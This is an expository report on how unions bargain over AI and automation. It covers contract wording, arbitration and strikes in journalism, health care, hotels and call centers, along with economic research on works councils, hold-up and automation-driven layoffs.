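A union that finds an AI tool in use must show that the tool fits the contract's definition. The Ziff Davis contract covers "generative" systems that can create content. Software that only decides which articles lead the homepage probably falls outside that definition because it creates no content. Journalists in Tacoma, however, worried that AI was burying their work this way. The definition also excludes "existing technologies" such as grammar checkers. Some grammar checkers can now rewrite whole paragraphs, and a company could argue that they are still exempt.

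Broadly worded clauses stay useful for longer as technology changes. In 2026 unions at several McClatchy papers filed grievances over the company's "content scaling agent", which repackages reporters' stories for different audiences. They relied on clauses that require advance notice of major technological changes, according to CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026). The unions have to prove that the change is major, but not that the tool fits a definition of AI.

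On August 17, 2026, an Ontario arbitration board rejected a proposed AI clause for hospital workers, reasoning that the existing article on technological change was broad enough to capture AI, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). The clause would have required hospitals to notify the Ontario Public Service Employees Union whenever they anticipated using AI. The hospitals did not agree to this, though notice is only the first step on the six-step scale. Ontario hospital workers may not strike, so a board sets any terms that the two sides cannot settle. The award covered 14,000 employees at 57 hospitals.

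The Politico arbitrator decided whether an employer had broken an existing commitment, whereas the Ontario board decided whether to impose a new one on employers. Such boards usually try to reach the result that free bargaining would have produced, so they are cautious about new terms. The union can still cite the board's reading of the old article if a hospital later claims that it doesn't cover AI. But clauses on technological change often apply only when a change affects jobs, so a hospital might still be able to test a tool without telling the union. The agreement also expires in March 2027, only seven months after the award.

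### Which words an arbitrator can enforce

How far a contract limits AI depends on its wording, as two contracts from the same union show. Under the Ziff Davis contract, the company "will not" lay off anyone in the bargaining unit "as a result of" introducing generative AI. Tech workers at *The New York Times*, who struck for eight days, got a committee "to discuss the potential impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence". The committee must meet twice a year if the union asks.

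The words "will not" prohibit an act, and a layoff happens to a specific person on a specific date. If the union proves a breach, the arbitrator can order the company to reinstate the worker. The word "discuss" requires only a conversation, so the *Times* could hold talks twice a year, change nothing, and still comply.

The phrase "as a result of" weakens the Ziff Davis clause because the union may have to prove that AI caused a layoff. A company that introduces an AI tool in March and dismisses six writers in June can blame falling advertising revenue. A stronger clause would treat any layoff within a year of a new tool as caused by AI unless the company showed another cause. The clause also lets the company leave jobs empty when people quit, whereas *The New Republic*'s contract bars the use of AI to fill vacancies.

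Smaller differences in wording can also decide a case. The examples below come from the contracts already mentioned, the excerpts that Kresge and colleagues collected, and employers' drafts that CJR and Digiday reported on.

| Harder to enforce | Easier to enforce | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Reasonable advance notice" (Ziff Davis) | 60 days' notice (Politico) | An arbitrator can count days |
| A committee "may make recommendations" (a CWA contract) | Written agreements "shall be binding on both Parties" (an aviation safety union) | The employer can ignore a recommendation |
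| Rules for content "substantially" created by AI (McClatchy's draft) | Rules for content AI creates or modifies "in whole or in part" (Ziff Davis) | Nobody has to decide how much is substantial |
| An AI policy the company can modify "from time to time" (Gannett's draft) | Human review written into the contract (Ziff Davis) | The employer cannot change a contract alone |

Vague wording can also deter an employer, as SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator argued about the "significant additional value" test.

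Even a clear duty can be easy to meet without achieving its purpose. The *Sacramento Bee* used McClatchy's tool to produce an article about sexual assault allegations that confused the experiences of different accusers. Setty (2026) reports in *Erroneous AI* that the reporters whose work the article drew on had reviewed it, as company policy required, and missed the mistake. A clause requiring human review would not have prevented this unless it also gave the reviewers enough time.

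Many employers resist firm wording because a contract lasts for years and AI changes quickly. Tyson Evans, an executive at the news organization ProPublica, told CJR that it is "just too soon to know" where the tools will end up. A union official quoted in *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) said employers in British Columbia have refused to bargain over AI language for the same reason. The concern is reasonable for clauses that name particular products. But an employer can promise not to lay anyone off because of AI without predicting what AI will be able to do, so one that refuses may simply want to keep the option of doing so.

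A common compromise is weaker language. In 2026, the University of Toronto and a union of 6,100 staff narrowly avoided a strike with a deal that included a "letter of intent" on AI. The letter recognizes a need to protect employee data and have people review employment decisions, but it doesn't offer outright protection from AI tools (Wexler, 2026, *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI*). A member of the bargaining team called it a first point on the board, which seems fair, since the union can ask for stronger terms next time.

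### Waiting for a decision

The Politico ruling came 15 months after the first grievances, when the convention and the debate were long over. Employees generally have to follow instructions while a grievance is pending, so an employer can keep using a disputed tool and make it routine before the hearing.

While a dispute awaits arbitration, an employer can stop a strike more easily than a union can stop the use of a new AI tool. A no-strike clause usually bars the union from striking to get a faster result, and a court can order strikers back to work if an arbitrator could settle their dispute. The union can ask a court to suspend use of the tool, but judges generally do this only when the arbitrator's decision would otherwise come too late to help.

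Workers can exercise some rights themselves, without an arbitrator. On March 27, 2026, more than 30 journalists at the *Sacramento Bee* told management that they would withhold their bylines from AI-generated stories. The paper's executive editor confirmed on April 1 that their names would stay off, according to The Washington Times (2026). At McClatchy's *Centre Daily Times*, which has no union, AI-generated stories carry the reporter's name and a note about AI assistance. However, a byline right does not stop the company from publishing the stories, and reporters at the *Idaho Statesman* fear that withholding their bylines will lower the page views that their managers track.

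### What a breach costs the employer

Labor arbitrators usually try to compensate workers for what they lost and seldom punish the employer. That works well for an illegal layoff, where the loss is wages. When an employer skips a 60-day notice period, the loss is hard to identify, so the likely remedy is an order to do what the contract required. NewsGuild's announcements of the Politico ruling and settlement mention no payment to the journalists.

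Suppose a publisher saves $300,000 by using a forbidden AI tool until an arbitrator orders it to stop. Without a financial penalty, the publisher keeps the $300,000. Even a penalty may not deter it, because the union may fail to discover the breach, pursue it, or win the case. If the union discovers half of all breaches, pursues 80 percent of those, and wins 60 percent of the cases it pursues, the publisher is penalized for 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 24 percent of breaches. The penalty would have to exceed $1.25 million to make the breach unprofitable. If the publisher had to disclose every AI tool and obeyed, the union would discover every breach, and the necessary penalty would fall by half to $625,000.

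Bad publicity can add to the pressure on an employer, especially a news company that sells accurate information. The Ziff Davis union used the industry's AI scandals to embarrass management during negotiations, and 92 percent of the unit pledged to strike on Amazon Prime Day, an important day for the company's revenue. An insurer has less reason to fear its customers' reaction if its use of claims software violates a notice clause.

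### When the contract runs out

When a US contract expires, the employer must generally keep most of its terms in place until the two sides reach a new agreement or an impasse, but it usually no longer has to arbitrate new disputes. If the employer breaks an AI clause during this period, the union may have to complain to the National Labor Relations Board, which can also take a long time. But the union is usually no longer bound by the no-strike clause either.

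Journalists at four McClatchy papers in Washington State struck for one day in May 2026 while negotiating over pay and AI. Their union represents only 31 people there (West, 2026, *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations*). They struck over alleged unfair labor practices, and an employer may not permanently replace workers who strike over such practices if the allegations are true. By July the *Bellingham Herald*'s staff had ratified a three-year contract with AI protections (Salish Current, 2026, *Bellingham Herald union members ratify new contract after strike*). One reporter called the AI language "pretty good" and the whole deal a rough compromise. If the contract has the usual no-strike clause, the staff will have to enforce that language through grievances until 2029.

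## What representation changes when firms automate

An employer can obey every AI clause in its contract and still treat its workers much as it would have without those clauses. It may have planned to keep them anyway, or it may protect them by hiring fewer new people. To find out what difference representation makes, researchers compare what happens to workers with and without a union or works council when new technology arrives. Most of this evidence concerns industrial robots, which do very different work from a chatbot.

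### German plants that bought their first robots

Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, followed production workers at German plants that installed robots for the first time between 2015 and 2018. They linked a survey of employers about robots and works councils to social security records of where each person worked and what they earned, even after they left the plant.

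The researchers paired each worker at a plant that bought robots with a similar worker at a plant that had none. Both were of the same sex, had similar pay and experience, and worked in the same broad occupation and industry at plants of similar size. Either both plants had a works council or neither did. The researchers then compared how far the paired workers' careers diverged at plants with and without a council. The sample covered 17,721 workers at 718 plants, all employed there for at least two years before the robots arrived.

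At plants with robots and a council, workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay than their counterparts at plants without robots. At plants with no council, robots made no clear difference to whether workers stayed. About 12 percent of production workers across the sample had left within three years, so 4 points is a large effect. But most people who left found other work. Without a council, robots reduced workers' chance of having any job by only about 1 point.

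Councils did more for older workers. At plants without one, workers aged 55 to 60 were about 3 percentage points less likely to have a job three years after the robots arrived. A council offset about 2 of those points. Councils had no effect on average pay, though people who stayed in routine manual jobs earned about 3.5 percent more than they would have without one. Councils cannot bargain over pay directly, but they can contest an employer's decision to move someone to a lower pay grade.

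The protection depended on how easily a plant could hire. In the quarter of plants facing the most job seekers per vacancy, a council made workers more likely to stay. In tighter labor markets, plants with and without councils kept their workers at similar rates, probably because replacements were hard to find. When the researchers split the plants at the median instead, the contrast was weaker.

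So a council helped most where workers were easiest to replace and had the least bargaining power of their own. A strike threat is weakest there, but a council's legal rights over dismissals stay the same when unemployment rises.

Councils did not make plants less likely to buy robots, and plants with councils had about as many robots per worker as plants without them. But plants with councils bought more of the large, productive robots that work behind a safety fence. They also trained a larger share of their workers each year. That gap widened from about 5 percentage points to 15 around the time the robots arrived, then fell back to 7. Before the robots, plants with councils produced about 12 percent more value per worker than plants without them, though that difference could be due to chance. Afterward they produced about 30 percent more.

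Findeisen and colleagues suggest that a firm that has to keep its workers will automate only where the gains cover the cost of keeping them. That is plausible, but these plant comparisons use only about 170 to 270 observations each, and the researchers call them descriptive. Well-run plants may simply be more likely both to have a council and to choose good robots.

The results on jobs are stronger but have a similar weakness. Workers decide whether to elect a council, and matching on size and pay cannot remove every difference between plants with and without one. The true margins of error are also probably wider than reported, because the researchers calculated them by matched pairs of workers, even though everyone at a plant shares the same council and robots.

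### Who pays for the protection

Existing staff at the German plants with councils kept their jobs, but some people the plants would otherwise have hired missed out without knowing it. These plants hired significantly fewer new workers around the time they bought robots, while their total employment changed no differently from that of other plants. The councils therefore affected who had the jobs more than how many jobs there were.

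Outsiders can also be people who already work for the employer indirectly. A German telecommunications union negotiated an agreement that automation would reduce subcontracting before it affected employees, according to Equitable Growth's *Research shows unions dampen support for right-wing populism*. The agreement protects the union's members, but the subcontractors' staff would lose work first.

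In the United States, young workers seem to have borne much of the burden. Huetsch (2024), in *Technological Change and Unions*, compared routine manual jobs, which machines can most easily take over, across metropolitan areas from 1980 onward. Union coverage of these jobs was 29 percentage points higher in a strongly unionized area (the 90th percentile) than in a weakly unionized one (the 10th).

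During the 1980s, the share of these jobs held by people under 30 fell by about 4 points more in the strongly unionized areas, a difference equal to 11 percent of the 1980 share. Young workers' pay relative to that of workers over 50 also fell by 9 points more in those areas. The pay difference between areas had disappeared by 2010, but the gap in the workforce lasted longer, moving up through the age groups as that generation grew older.

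Routine manual jobs declined faster in more unionized areas. Their share of employment fell by an extra 2.5 percentage points there in the 1980s, which is 40 percent of the average decline across all areas. By 2019, the difference had shrunk to about 1 point. Huetsch's explanation is that unions make layoffs expensive, so firms have reason to shrink by not replacing workers who leave. A firm that expects to automate more later also has reason to start early, because anyone it does not hire now is someone it will not have to lay off.

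Huetsch also built a model to estimate how this shift affected each generation. In the model, strong unions reduced older workers' losses from automation by up to 4 percent of their lifetime consumption and raised new entrants' losses by up to 2 percent. Entrants lose less than older workers gain because entrants can choose another occupation. But those who do compete with the people already working in that occupation and push down their pay.

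The main weakness is that Huetsch measured unionization between 1995 and 2005, long after the changes it is meant to explain. Older workers are more likely to belong to unions, so an area that had stopped hiring young people for some other reason would also have had a higher union rate by then. Measures going back to 1986 gave similar results, but even those were taken after the changes began. The deep recession of the early 1980s could also have affected the results, because it hit unionized industries such as steel. Huetsch adjusted for each area's mix of industries in 1980, which should remove some of that effect.

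In survey data from South Korean workplaces with fewer than 300 employees, covering 2015 to 2019, new automation in non-union workplaces was accompanied by a rise of about 9 percentage points in the share of workers under 35 and about 12 points in the share of unskilled production workers. The share of skilled production workers fell by 17 points. Automation apparently let these employers replace experienced workers with cheaper, younger ones. In unionized workplaces, none of these shares clearly changed. The evidence that unions cancelled a rise in total hiring is weaker. Only about a fifth of the observations came from unionized workplaces, which may also have automated different tasks.

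Young workers can lose out even without a union. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarizes early payroll evidence of a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Unions are rare in many of these occupations, such as programming, so they are unlikely to be the main cause. AI may be better at the tasks employers give to beginners, or employers may find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people, even where dismissal is cheap. A contract that protects only current staff would add to young workers' losses.

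### When bargaining power discourages investment

Workers' bargaining power can also deter employers from creating jobs. Suppose a manufacturer is considering a plant that will cost $100 million and bring in $150 million over its life, after paying for materials. The workers could earn $20 million elsewhere, and the two sides split any surplus equally.

If the workers and the company agree on pay before the company builds, the surplus is $150 million − $100 million − $20 million = $30 million. The workers get $35 million and the company makes a profit of $15 million.

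If they agree on pay after the company builds, the company has already spent the $100 million. If talks fail, it can recover only the resale value of the equipment. Suppose the equipment is so specialized that this is $20 million. The surplus to divide is now $150 million − $20 million − $20 million = $110 million, so the workers can get $75 million. The company would lose $25 million overall, so it will not build the plant if it expects this outcome.

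| All figures in $ million | Plant and equipment | Pay | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay agreed before building | 100 | 35 | 15 |
| Pay agreed later, specialized equipment (resale value 20) | 100 | 75 | −25 |
| Pay agreed later, standard equipment (resale value 90) | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Fully automated plant | 145 | 0 | 5 |

The economist Paul Grout set out this version of the hold-up problem formally in 1984. The workers lose too, because they end up with $20 million elsewhere instead of $35 million at the plant. Both sides would gain if the union could promise to accept $35 million, but a plant may run for 30 years and few union contracts last longer than six years.

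The automated plant in the last row of the table wastes $25 million, because it costs $145 million to do what $100 million of equipment and $20 million of workers' time could do. But the company prefers it to a specialized plant that needs workers, because nobody at the automated plant can demand a share of the return. Hold-up can therefore shift investment from equipment that people operate to equipment that replaces them.

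In *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, Presidente (2022) looked for both effects in 18 industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, between 1993 and 2015. To measure how much of an industry's investment is hard to recover, Presidente used the share of second-hand equipment in US firms' equipment purchases in 1994, since firms buy little of it where equipment is too specialized to resell. By this measure, carmaking and chemicals had the most to lose and construction the least.

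Countries with stronger labor institutions installed more robots in the industries where investment was hardest to recover. The difference was 0.2 to 0.4 robots a year per 1,000 workers, against an average of about 0.5. This estimate compares a country with none of the protection to one with all of it, so it overstates the effect of realistic differences. But total investment per worker in the same industries was roughly a quarter lower where employee representation was strong or the constitution protected labor rights. Robots also spread faster in countries and industries with more strikes before 1995.

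The result depended on the measure of labor's strength. Constitutional rights, employee representation and union coverage were associated with more robots, though the evidence for two of them was weak. Union density had no detectable association. Presidente warns that the relationship may not be causal, since industry-level data can hide more important differences between firms.

The German study found that works councils made plants no more or less likely to adopt robots. The two results may be compatible, because a works council cannot strike or negotiate general pay rises, so it can claim much less of the return on a new plant than a union can.

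Palagashvili and Sharfuddin (2025), in *Do More Powerful Unions Generate Better Pro-Worker Outcomes?*, reviewed 147 studies and concluded that powerful unions tend to reduce investment, research spending and job growth. Based on a single economic model, they attribute 55 percent of the fall in the Rust Belt's share of US manufacturing jobs between 1950 and 2000 to labor conflict. They work at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, and want to loosen US unions' exclusive right to represent a workplace. That is a reason to read their summary with care, although the mechanism they describe is standard economics.

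If the union in the example also won a ban on the automated plant, the company would build nothing. Everyone would do better under a long contract that settled both pay and staffing before construction. Agnolin and colleagues found that robots tend to reduce union density, so without such a contract, an employer that automates also faces a weaker union in the next negotiation.

### The sales that layoffs cost other firms

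A union can get everything it wants from its own employer and still be hurt by what other employers do. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) mathematically models one way this could happen. In the model, a firm that replaces staff with AI keeps the whole saving, but the laid-off workers spend less, which hurts every firm that sold to them.

Suppose ten identical firms pay each worker $50,000 a year. AI can do a worker's job for $15,000, so each replacement saves the firm $35,000. A laid-off worker recovers 30 percent of her income from a new job or benefits, which leaves her $35,000 short. She would have spent half of that, or $17,500, on the ten firms' products. Her former employer loses a tenth of those sales, or $1,750, and its nine rivals lose the other $15,750.

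A firm's gain from automating one more job is

*s* − *ℓ*/*N* − *kα*

where *s* is the saving, *ℓ* is the lost spending and *N* is the number of firms. The share of jobs the firm has already automated is *α*, and *kα* is the cost of fitting AI into the next one, which rises as the easy jobs run out. If the ten firms decided together, they would count all of the lost spending, and the gain would be *s* − *ℓ* − *kα*.

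Firms stop automating when the gain reaches zero. On these numbers, they stop at $33,250/*k* when each firm decides alone and at $17,500/*k* when they decide together, so firms acting alone automate 1.9 times as many jobs as would maximize their combined profits. Knowing this does not help them, because a firm that held back would still lose sales from its rivals' layoffs and would also give up its own savings. In the model, workers and owners both end up worse off.

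If the union at each firm wins severance of $10,000 for every job replaced, the saving per job falls to $25,000. The laid-off worker spends half her severance on the firms' products, so the lost spending falls to $12,500, and rivals still lose $11,250 of that. Severance reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the rivals who lose the sales are not part of the negotiation. Removing it would take severance of $35,000, which would use up the entire saving. A strong union could instead cap the number of jobs its employer automates, but it would set the cap to suit its own members, and the other nine firms could carry on as before.

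Firms that agreed to limit automation would take more of the lost sales into account. If eight of the ten firms did so, they would exceed the jointly optimal level of automation by a fifth as much as a very large number of firms acting separately would. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that such an agreement could last, because each firm would gain by breaking it and its rivals could not see how much it had automated. They conclude that collective bargaining cannot solve the problem and propose a tax on each automated job equal to the sales it costs rivals, which is $15,750 in this example.

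Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's objection applies to voluntary agreements. A sectoral agreement that the government extends to every firm, as in France, is binding, and union members inside each firm could often see whether the firm was complying. The model therefore supports sectoral bargaining more than they acknowledge.

The result depends heavily on how laid-off workers fare. If they soon found jobs that paid as well, no spending would be lost, and if their new jobs paid better, firms would automate too little. In the basic version, owners spend none of their extra profits on the firms' products, but the problem gets smaller when they spend some. The model also has no central bank that could cut interest rates when spending falls.

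The share of income that workers spend within their own industry matters just as much. A share of half is far too high for any single industry; call center staff, for example, buy almost nothing from call centers. For the effect to be large, the ten firms would have to represent much of the economy, and then an agreement in any one sector could not fix it. The model contains no data, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that layoffs have not yet reached the scale at which the effect would be visible. They suggest looking for falling profits during mass layoffs, especially in industries with many competing firms.

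### From robots to AI

There is less evidence on AI itself. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of managers at 440 German companies. Among companies that saw productivity gains from AI, 40 percent had used those gains to cut staff, 70 percent to cut overtime, and 82 percent to improve products and reduce errors. Managers may be more willing to report quality improvements than layoffs. Every company surveyed had a works council, so the results cannot show whether companies without one cut more jobs.

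Many councils in the survey made little use of their rights. About half were involved in introducing new technology, but only 35 percent were involved in planning it, when employers make many of the important choices. Only 17 percent had used their right to bring in an outside expert on AI. Written agreements on AI are still uncommon but spreading. Of the 233 councils interviewed, 31 reported having one, compared with 4 of 224 a year earlier.

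Better evidence may come from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a project that combines German company records with new surveys of employers. It will examine whether works councils affect the kind of AI firms adopt, a question it describes as "largely unstudied". The project runs until September 2028.

The findings about hiring will probably carry over to AI. If a contract makes layoffs more expensive than leaving vacancies unfilled, an employer has the same reason to shrink by attrition whether it is buying robots or software. A call center where a third of the staff leave every year could halve its workforce in under two years just by not replacing them.

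Hold-up may matter less in offices than in factories. An insurer can rent AI by the month and has little specialized equipment that its staff could threaten to idle in a dispute. Employers at ports and car plants invest heavily in equipment, so their incentive to choose machines that need no workers should be as strong with AI as it was with earlier robots.

The protection that German councils gave existing workers is less certain to carry over to AI. Installing robots takes months, which gives a council time to negotiate and the plant time to retrain people, whereas an employer can give a whole department an AI tool in a day. Plants that adopt robots also tend to grow, so they can find other work for the people the robots displace. A company that uses AI to produce the same output with fewer people has no such work to offer. If the AI keeps improving, it may also soon be able to do the jobs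 that staff retrained for.

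## Occupations compared

Few groups of workers have every source of bargaining power. AI researchers are among the hardest people to replace, but nearly all negotiate individually, and they have won no binding limit on how their employers use AI. Las Vegas hotels can train a new cleaner within weeks, yet the city's hotel cleaners have had a say over new technology since 2018.

The table rates ten groups on four sources of power and shows where the strongest limit each has won, by contract or by law, falls on the six-step scale. A high rating means more bargaining power in every column except replaceability, where it means less. The car workers are employed by Hyundai in South Korea. All the other groups are American, including the hotel and casino staff, who work on the Las Vegas Strip.

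| Group | Cost of a strike | Replaceability | Coverage | Legal rights | Strongest AI limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dockworkers | High: cargo stops within hours | Medium: automated cranes take years to install | High: one contract from Maine to Texas | Medium: a court can suspend a strike for 80 days | 6, a ban on full automation |
| Actors | High: a half-shot film needs its lead | Medium: stars are unique, extras are not | High: nearly all big studio productions | High: many states protect faces and voices | 6, a ban on replicas of strikers |
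| Screenwriters | Medium: studios can live off finished programs for months | Medium: AI can draft, but the guild has most experienced writers | High: nearly all big studio productions | Medium: copyright requires a human author | 5, minimum staffing |
| Car workers | High: Hyundai's lines stopped for 120 hours | Medium: Hyundai is adding robots and capacity abroad | High: one union of about 40,000 | Medium: they can strike once mediation fails | 2, consultation |
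| Nurses | Medium: hospitals can hire agency nurses at a high price | Low: the work needs a licence and a person at the bedside | Medium: strong in California and New York, weak in much of the South | High: licensing and, in California, staffing ratios | 5, reserved work, by California law |
| Hotel and casino staff | High: an empty room earns nothing, and the big casinos bargain together in time | Medium: the jobs take little training but cannot move | High: most of the Strip | Low: no law reserves their work | 4, severance pay |
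| Journalists | Low: publishers can run agency copy | Medium: AI can rewrite news but gathers little of it | Medium: many large newsrooms, few small ones | Low: the publisher owns their articles | 5, no AI in vacant jobs, at one magazine |
| Call-center staff | Low: calls can go to another site | High: AI or workers abroad can answer | Low: mostly telephone companies | Medium: callers in California can reach a person | 5, reserved work, by California law |
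| Software engineers | Medium: systems run until something breaks | Medium: AI writes code, but old systems need people who know them | Low: 4.4 percent of computer and mathematical workers | Low: the employer owns their code | 2, consultation, at one newspaper |
| AI researchers | High: a lab that stops falls behind its rivals | Low: few people have the skills | Low: nearly all bargain individually | Medium: California lets them join a rival and protects whistleblowers | None |

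These ratings are judgments, and some cover groups whose members differ widely. For example, a studio can replace an extra in an hour. The last column shows the best result anyone in the group has won, and most journalists and software engineers have won nothing comparable.

### Nurses and other health workers

Kaiser Permanente is a nonprofit health insurer that runs its own hospitals and clinics and employs more than 240,000 people. About 62,000 of them, including nurses, technicians and service staff, bargain through the Alliance of Health Care Unions. In August 2025 the two sides agreed on AI terms that *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) calls a landmark.

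Seventeen representatives from each side had spent more than 150 hours discussing AI. They disagreed mainly over when workers should get involved. The unions wanted a role from "inception", when managers first decide which problem a tool should solve. Management preferred to involve workers later, and one manager warned that the word "inception" would lead to grievances because nobody could say exactly when a project had begun.

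*AI and Technology* (2025), the final text from Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, avoids the problem by providing for employee input that "may include" identifying problems. It sets up a task force of five union and five management members, which will hear about planned AI systems and make recommendations. Kaiser must tell the unions about new AI that monitors productivity or performance. More than 3,500 existing teams of staff and managers will get training to propose uses for AI.

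These terms belong on the bottom two steps of the scale. Kochan and colleagues acknowledge that the statement of principles contains no clear, enforceable guardrails. They had some reason to judge the agreement favorably, since it resembles ideas on worker involvement that Kochan had presented to both sides before the talks.

Kaiser's workers already had a stronger protection, a guarantee against layoffs caused by restructuring or new technology. Kaiser and its unions negotiated it in the late 1990s, when they formed a partnership after a period of strikes. It covered the move to electronic medical records and is still in force. It is on the fourth step, even though it does not mention AI. The unions could be flexible about the task force because they were not relying on it to save jobs.

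Kaiser also had its own reasons to agree. According to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal*, frontline workers were more receptive to AI when union representatives they knew reassured them. Both sides gain if that reassurance gets a new system working sooner.

Pay was harder to agree on. In early October 2025 Kaiser offered raises of 21.5 percent over four years. The unions struck twice, and the second strike began in January 2026 with about 30,000 workers. Another union's strike in February forced some pharmacies and laboratories to close, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Massive Kaiser Permanente strike ends, though contracts are still being finalized*. In March the unions accepted 21.5 percent. One of them, OFNHP (2026), told its members that Kaiser had also refused full back pay.

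The strikes may have won other terms, but they did not change Kaiser's main offer. One likely reason is that Kaiser's 12.9 million members pay for their insurance whether or not a clinic is open that week. A hospital paid for each operation would lose income much faster.

Kaiser also stopped negotiating with the Alliance as a whole and signed 52 separate agreements, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026). The AI terms are attached to each one. OFNHP argues that local contracts are easier to enforce because it can file grievances under them. But separate contracts could make it harder for the unions to strike together next time.

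Nurses in New York City got AI terms only after a long strike. More than 15,000 nurses at three hospital systems walked out on January 12, 2026, and stayed out for 41 days, according to AJMC (2026). Federal law requires health care unions to give ten days' notice of a strike, which gives hospitals time to hire agency nurses. Fortune (2026) reported that the deal at one system, NewYork-Presbyterian, included the union's first AI safeguards there. The nurses also won enforceable limits on the number of patients per nurse. Like the minimum number of writers on a television series, these limits may protect more jobs than an AI clause because they apply whatever software the hospital buys.

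### Hotels and casinos

In 2018, the hospitality union UNITE HERE's contracts covering nearly 100,000 hotel workers were about to expire. Marriott had introduced an app that told housekeepers which room to clean next. It often sent them back and forth across a floor with heavy carts, which a union spokeswoman described to Fortune as "a wild-goose chase".

The union asked for a right to negotiate whenever an employer introduces new technology during a contract, rather than bargaining only over the app, which Marriott might have replaced a year later. Marriott workers in eight cities struck and won that right, along with 165 days' notice. Harrison (2026), in *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win*, reports that such clauses typically cover technology that changes or eliminates jobs, and keep any new jobs it creates in the union.

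The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's *Lifting Up Worker Voice on Technology* reports that UNITE HERE has used these clauses to negotiate more than 100 times. About a quarter of the union's members had them at the end of 2019, and about two thirds have them now. These figures come from the union, and they don't include how many of the negotiations changed what an employer did.

A dispute over machines that mix cocktails changed the economics of automation in casinos. MGM's Mandalay Bay installed one, and servers had to enter the orders and wait for the drinks. A server told The Nevada Independent, in *In Vegas casino union dispute, balancing tech and a personal touch*, that large orders could take ten minutes and that customers sometimes left before she returned, which cost her tips. When casinos introduced such machines, servers recorded the bartending work they were doing and won the largest arbitration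 awards in the union's history. The union had not banned the machines, but casinos now had to pay for the extra work, and according to Harrison, the awards made the machines unprofitable.

In 2023 the Culinary Union, UNITE HERE's Las Vegas affiliate, negotiated five-year contracts for about 35,000 workers at MGM, Caesars and Wynn. It set a strike deadline a week before the city's new Formula 1 race, and all three companies settled in time. Anyone they lay off because of technology gets six months of health and pension benefits and $2,000 for each year of service, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *MGM workers cast 99 percent of votes for Culinary union contract*. The companies must also give six months' notice of new technology and train the workers it affects.

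A bartender with 20 years' service would get $40,000, which is a lot of money to someone who has just lost a job but less of a deterrent to the casino. If replacing the bartender saves $60,000 a year in pay and benefits, the casino recovers the payment in eight months. For a bartender with five years' service, it recovers the payment in two months. The payment therefore most discourages a casino from laying off its longest-serving staff, and does very little to stop it from automating jobs with high turnover.

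The union's strength in Las Vegas comes partly from bargaining with the big casinos at the same time. Workers at one Seattle hotel, the Embassy Suites, had to strike for 85 days before they won, according to Jacobin's *The Longest Hotel Strike in Washington State History* (2026). An owner can survive one bad season at one hotel, but three casino companies shut down during a Formula 1 race would all lose their best customers at once. With similar timing, New York's hotel union won a 50 percent raise over eight years in May 2026, just before the soccer World Cup, according to West Side Spirit's *Hotel Management and Union Ratify New Hotel Workers Agreement* (2026).

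### Call centers

A company can send a call to another country in seconds, and increasingly to an AI system, so call-center staff who strike alone have little leverage. The best results in the industry come from call-center staff who bargain alongside workers who have more leverage.

In 2016, between 35,000 and 40,000 Verizon workers struck for 45 days, partly to stop the company from moving more call-center work to the Philippines and Mexico. Most of the strikers installed and repaired telephone, internet and television lines. Verizon's replacement workers were busy helping existing customers, so the company connected far fewer new ones. Fortune (2016) reported that Verizon's finance chief publicly admitted this. A settlement followed within days.

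Verizon agreed to add 1,300 US call-center jobs and raise pay by almost 11 percent, according to Next TV's *CWA, IBEW Members Ratify Verizon Contract*. It had been offering 7.5 percent. The installers' strike hurt Verizon most, and the call-center staff shared the gains because they were part of the same dispute. Call-center staff at an outside contractor lack this leverage because they have no installers to strike with them.

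The CWA, the communications workers' union that led that strike, has also limited monitoring in its contracts with AT&T, Verizon and other telephone companies. These contracts restrict how many calls a supervisor can listen to and prevent the companies from using recordings to punish workers, according to *Unions Give Workers a Voice Over How AI Affects Their Jobs*, a report from the Center for American Progress. The union won these clauses long before software could score every call. If an arbitrator decides that automated scoring counts as monitoring, a clause from the 1990s could strictly limit AI.

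In March 2026, CWA members at Verizon ratified an extension of their contracts until August 2030, according to NABET-CWA's *CWA Members Ratify Contracts with Verizon*. The extension adds union jobs and keeps the members' work-from-home agreement.

Workers in call centers without a union will find it hard to form one. In *Testimony of Sara Steffens*, the former CWA officer told Congress that the labor board now takes more than 400 days to turn the typical worker's complaint into a formal charge. In a call center where a third of the staff leave every year, more than a third of those who saw a colleague dismissed for organizing would have left by then. This helps explain why the CWA asked the California legislature for a law that lets customers reach a person.

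### ZeniMax and the software industry

ZeniMax's video game testers are not especially hard to replace, since the company can hire contractors and software can do some of the testing. But about 300 of them formed a CWA union in January 2023, and the contract they ratified in 2025 gives them notice of new AI tools and the right to bargain over them. It also requires AI to support workers rather than replace them.

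The testers benefited from their employer's other business interests. In 2022 ZeniMax's owner, Microsoft, was trying to persuade regulators to let it buy the game company Activision Blizzard for $69 billion. It promised the CWA not to oppose unions at Activision, and the union then supported the purchase. Microsoft stayed neutral at ZeniMax too, so the testers avoided the opposition that most employers mount and that defeats many union drives.

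They still had to bargain for more than two years, and they authorized a strike shortly before reaching a deal. The contract does not protect them from layoffs for other reasons. In July 2025, weeks after they ratified it, Microsoft announced about 9,000 job cuts across the company and cancelled a game that a ZeniMax studio was developing.

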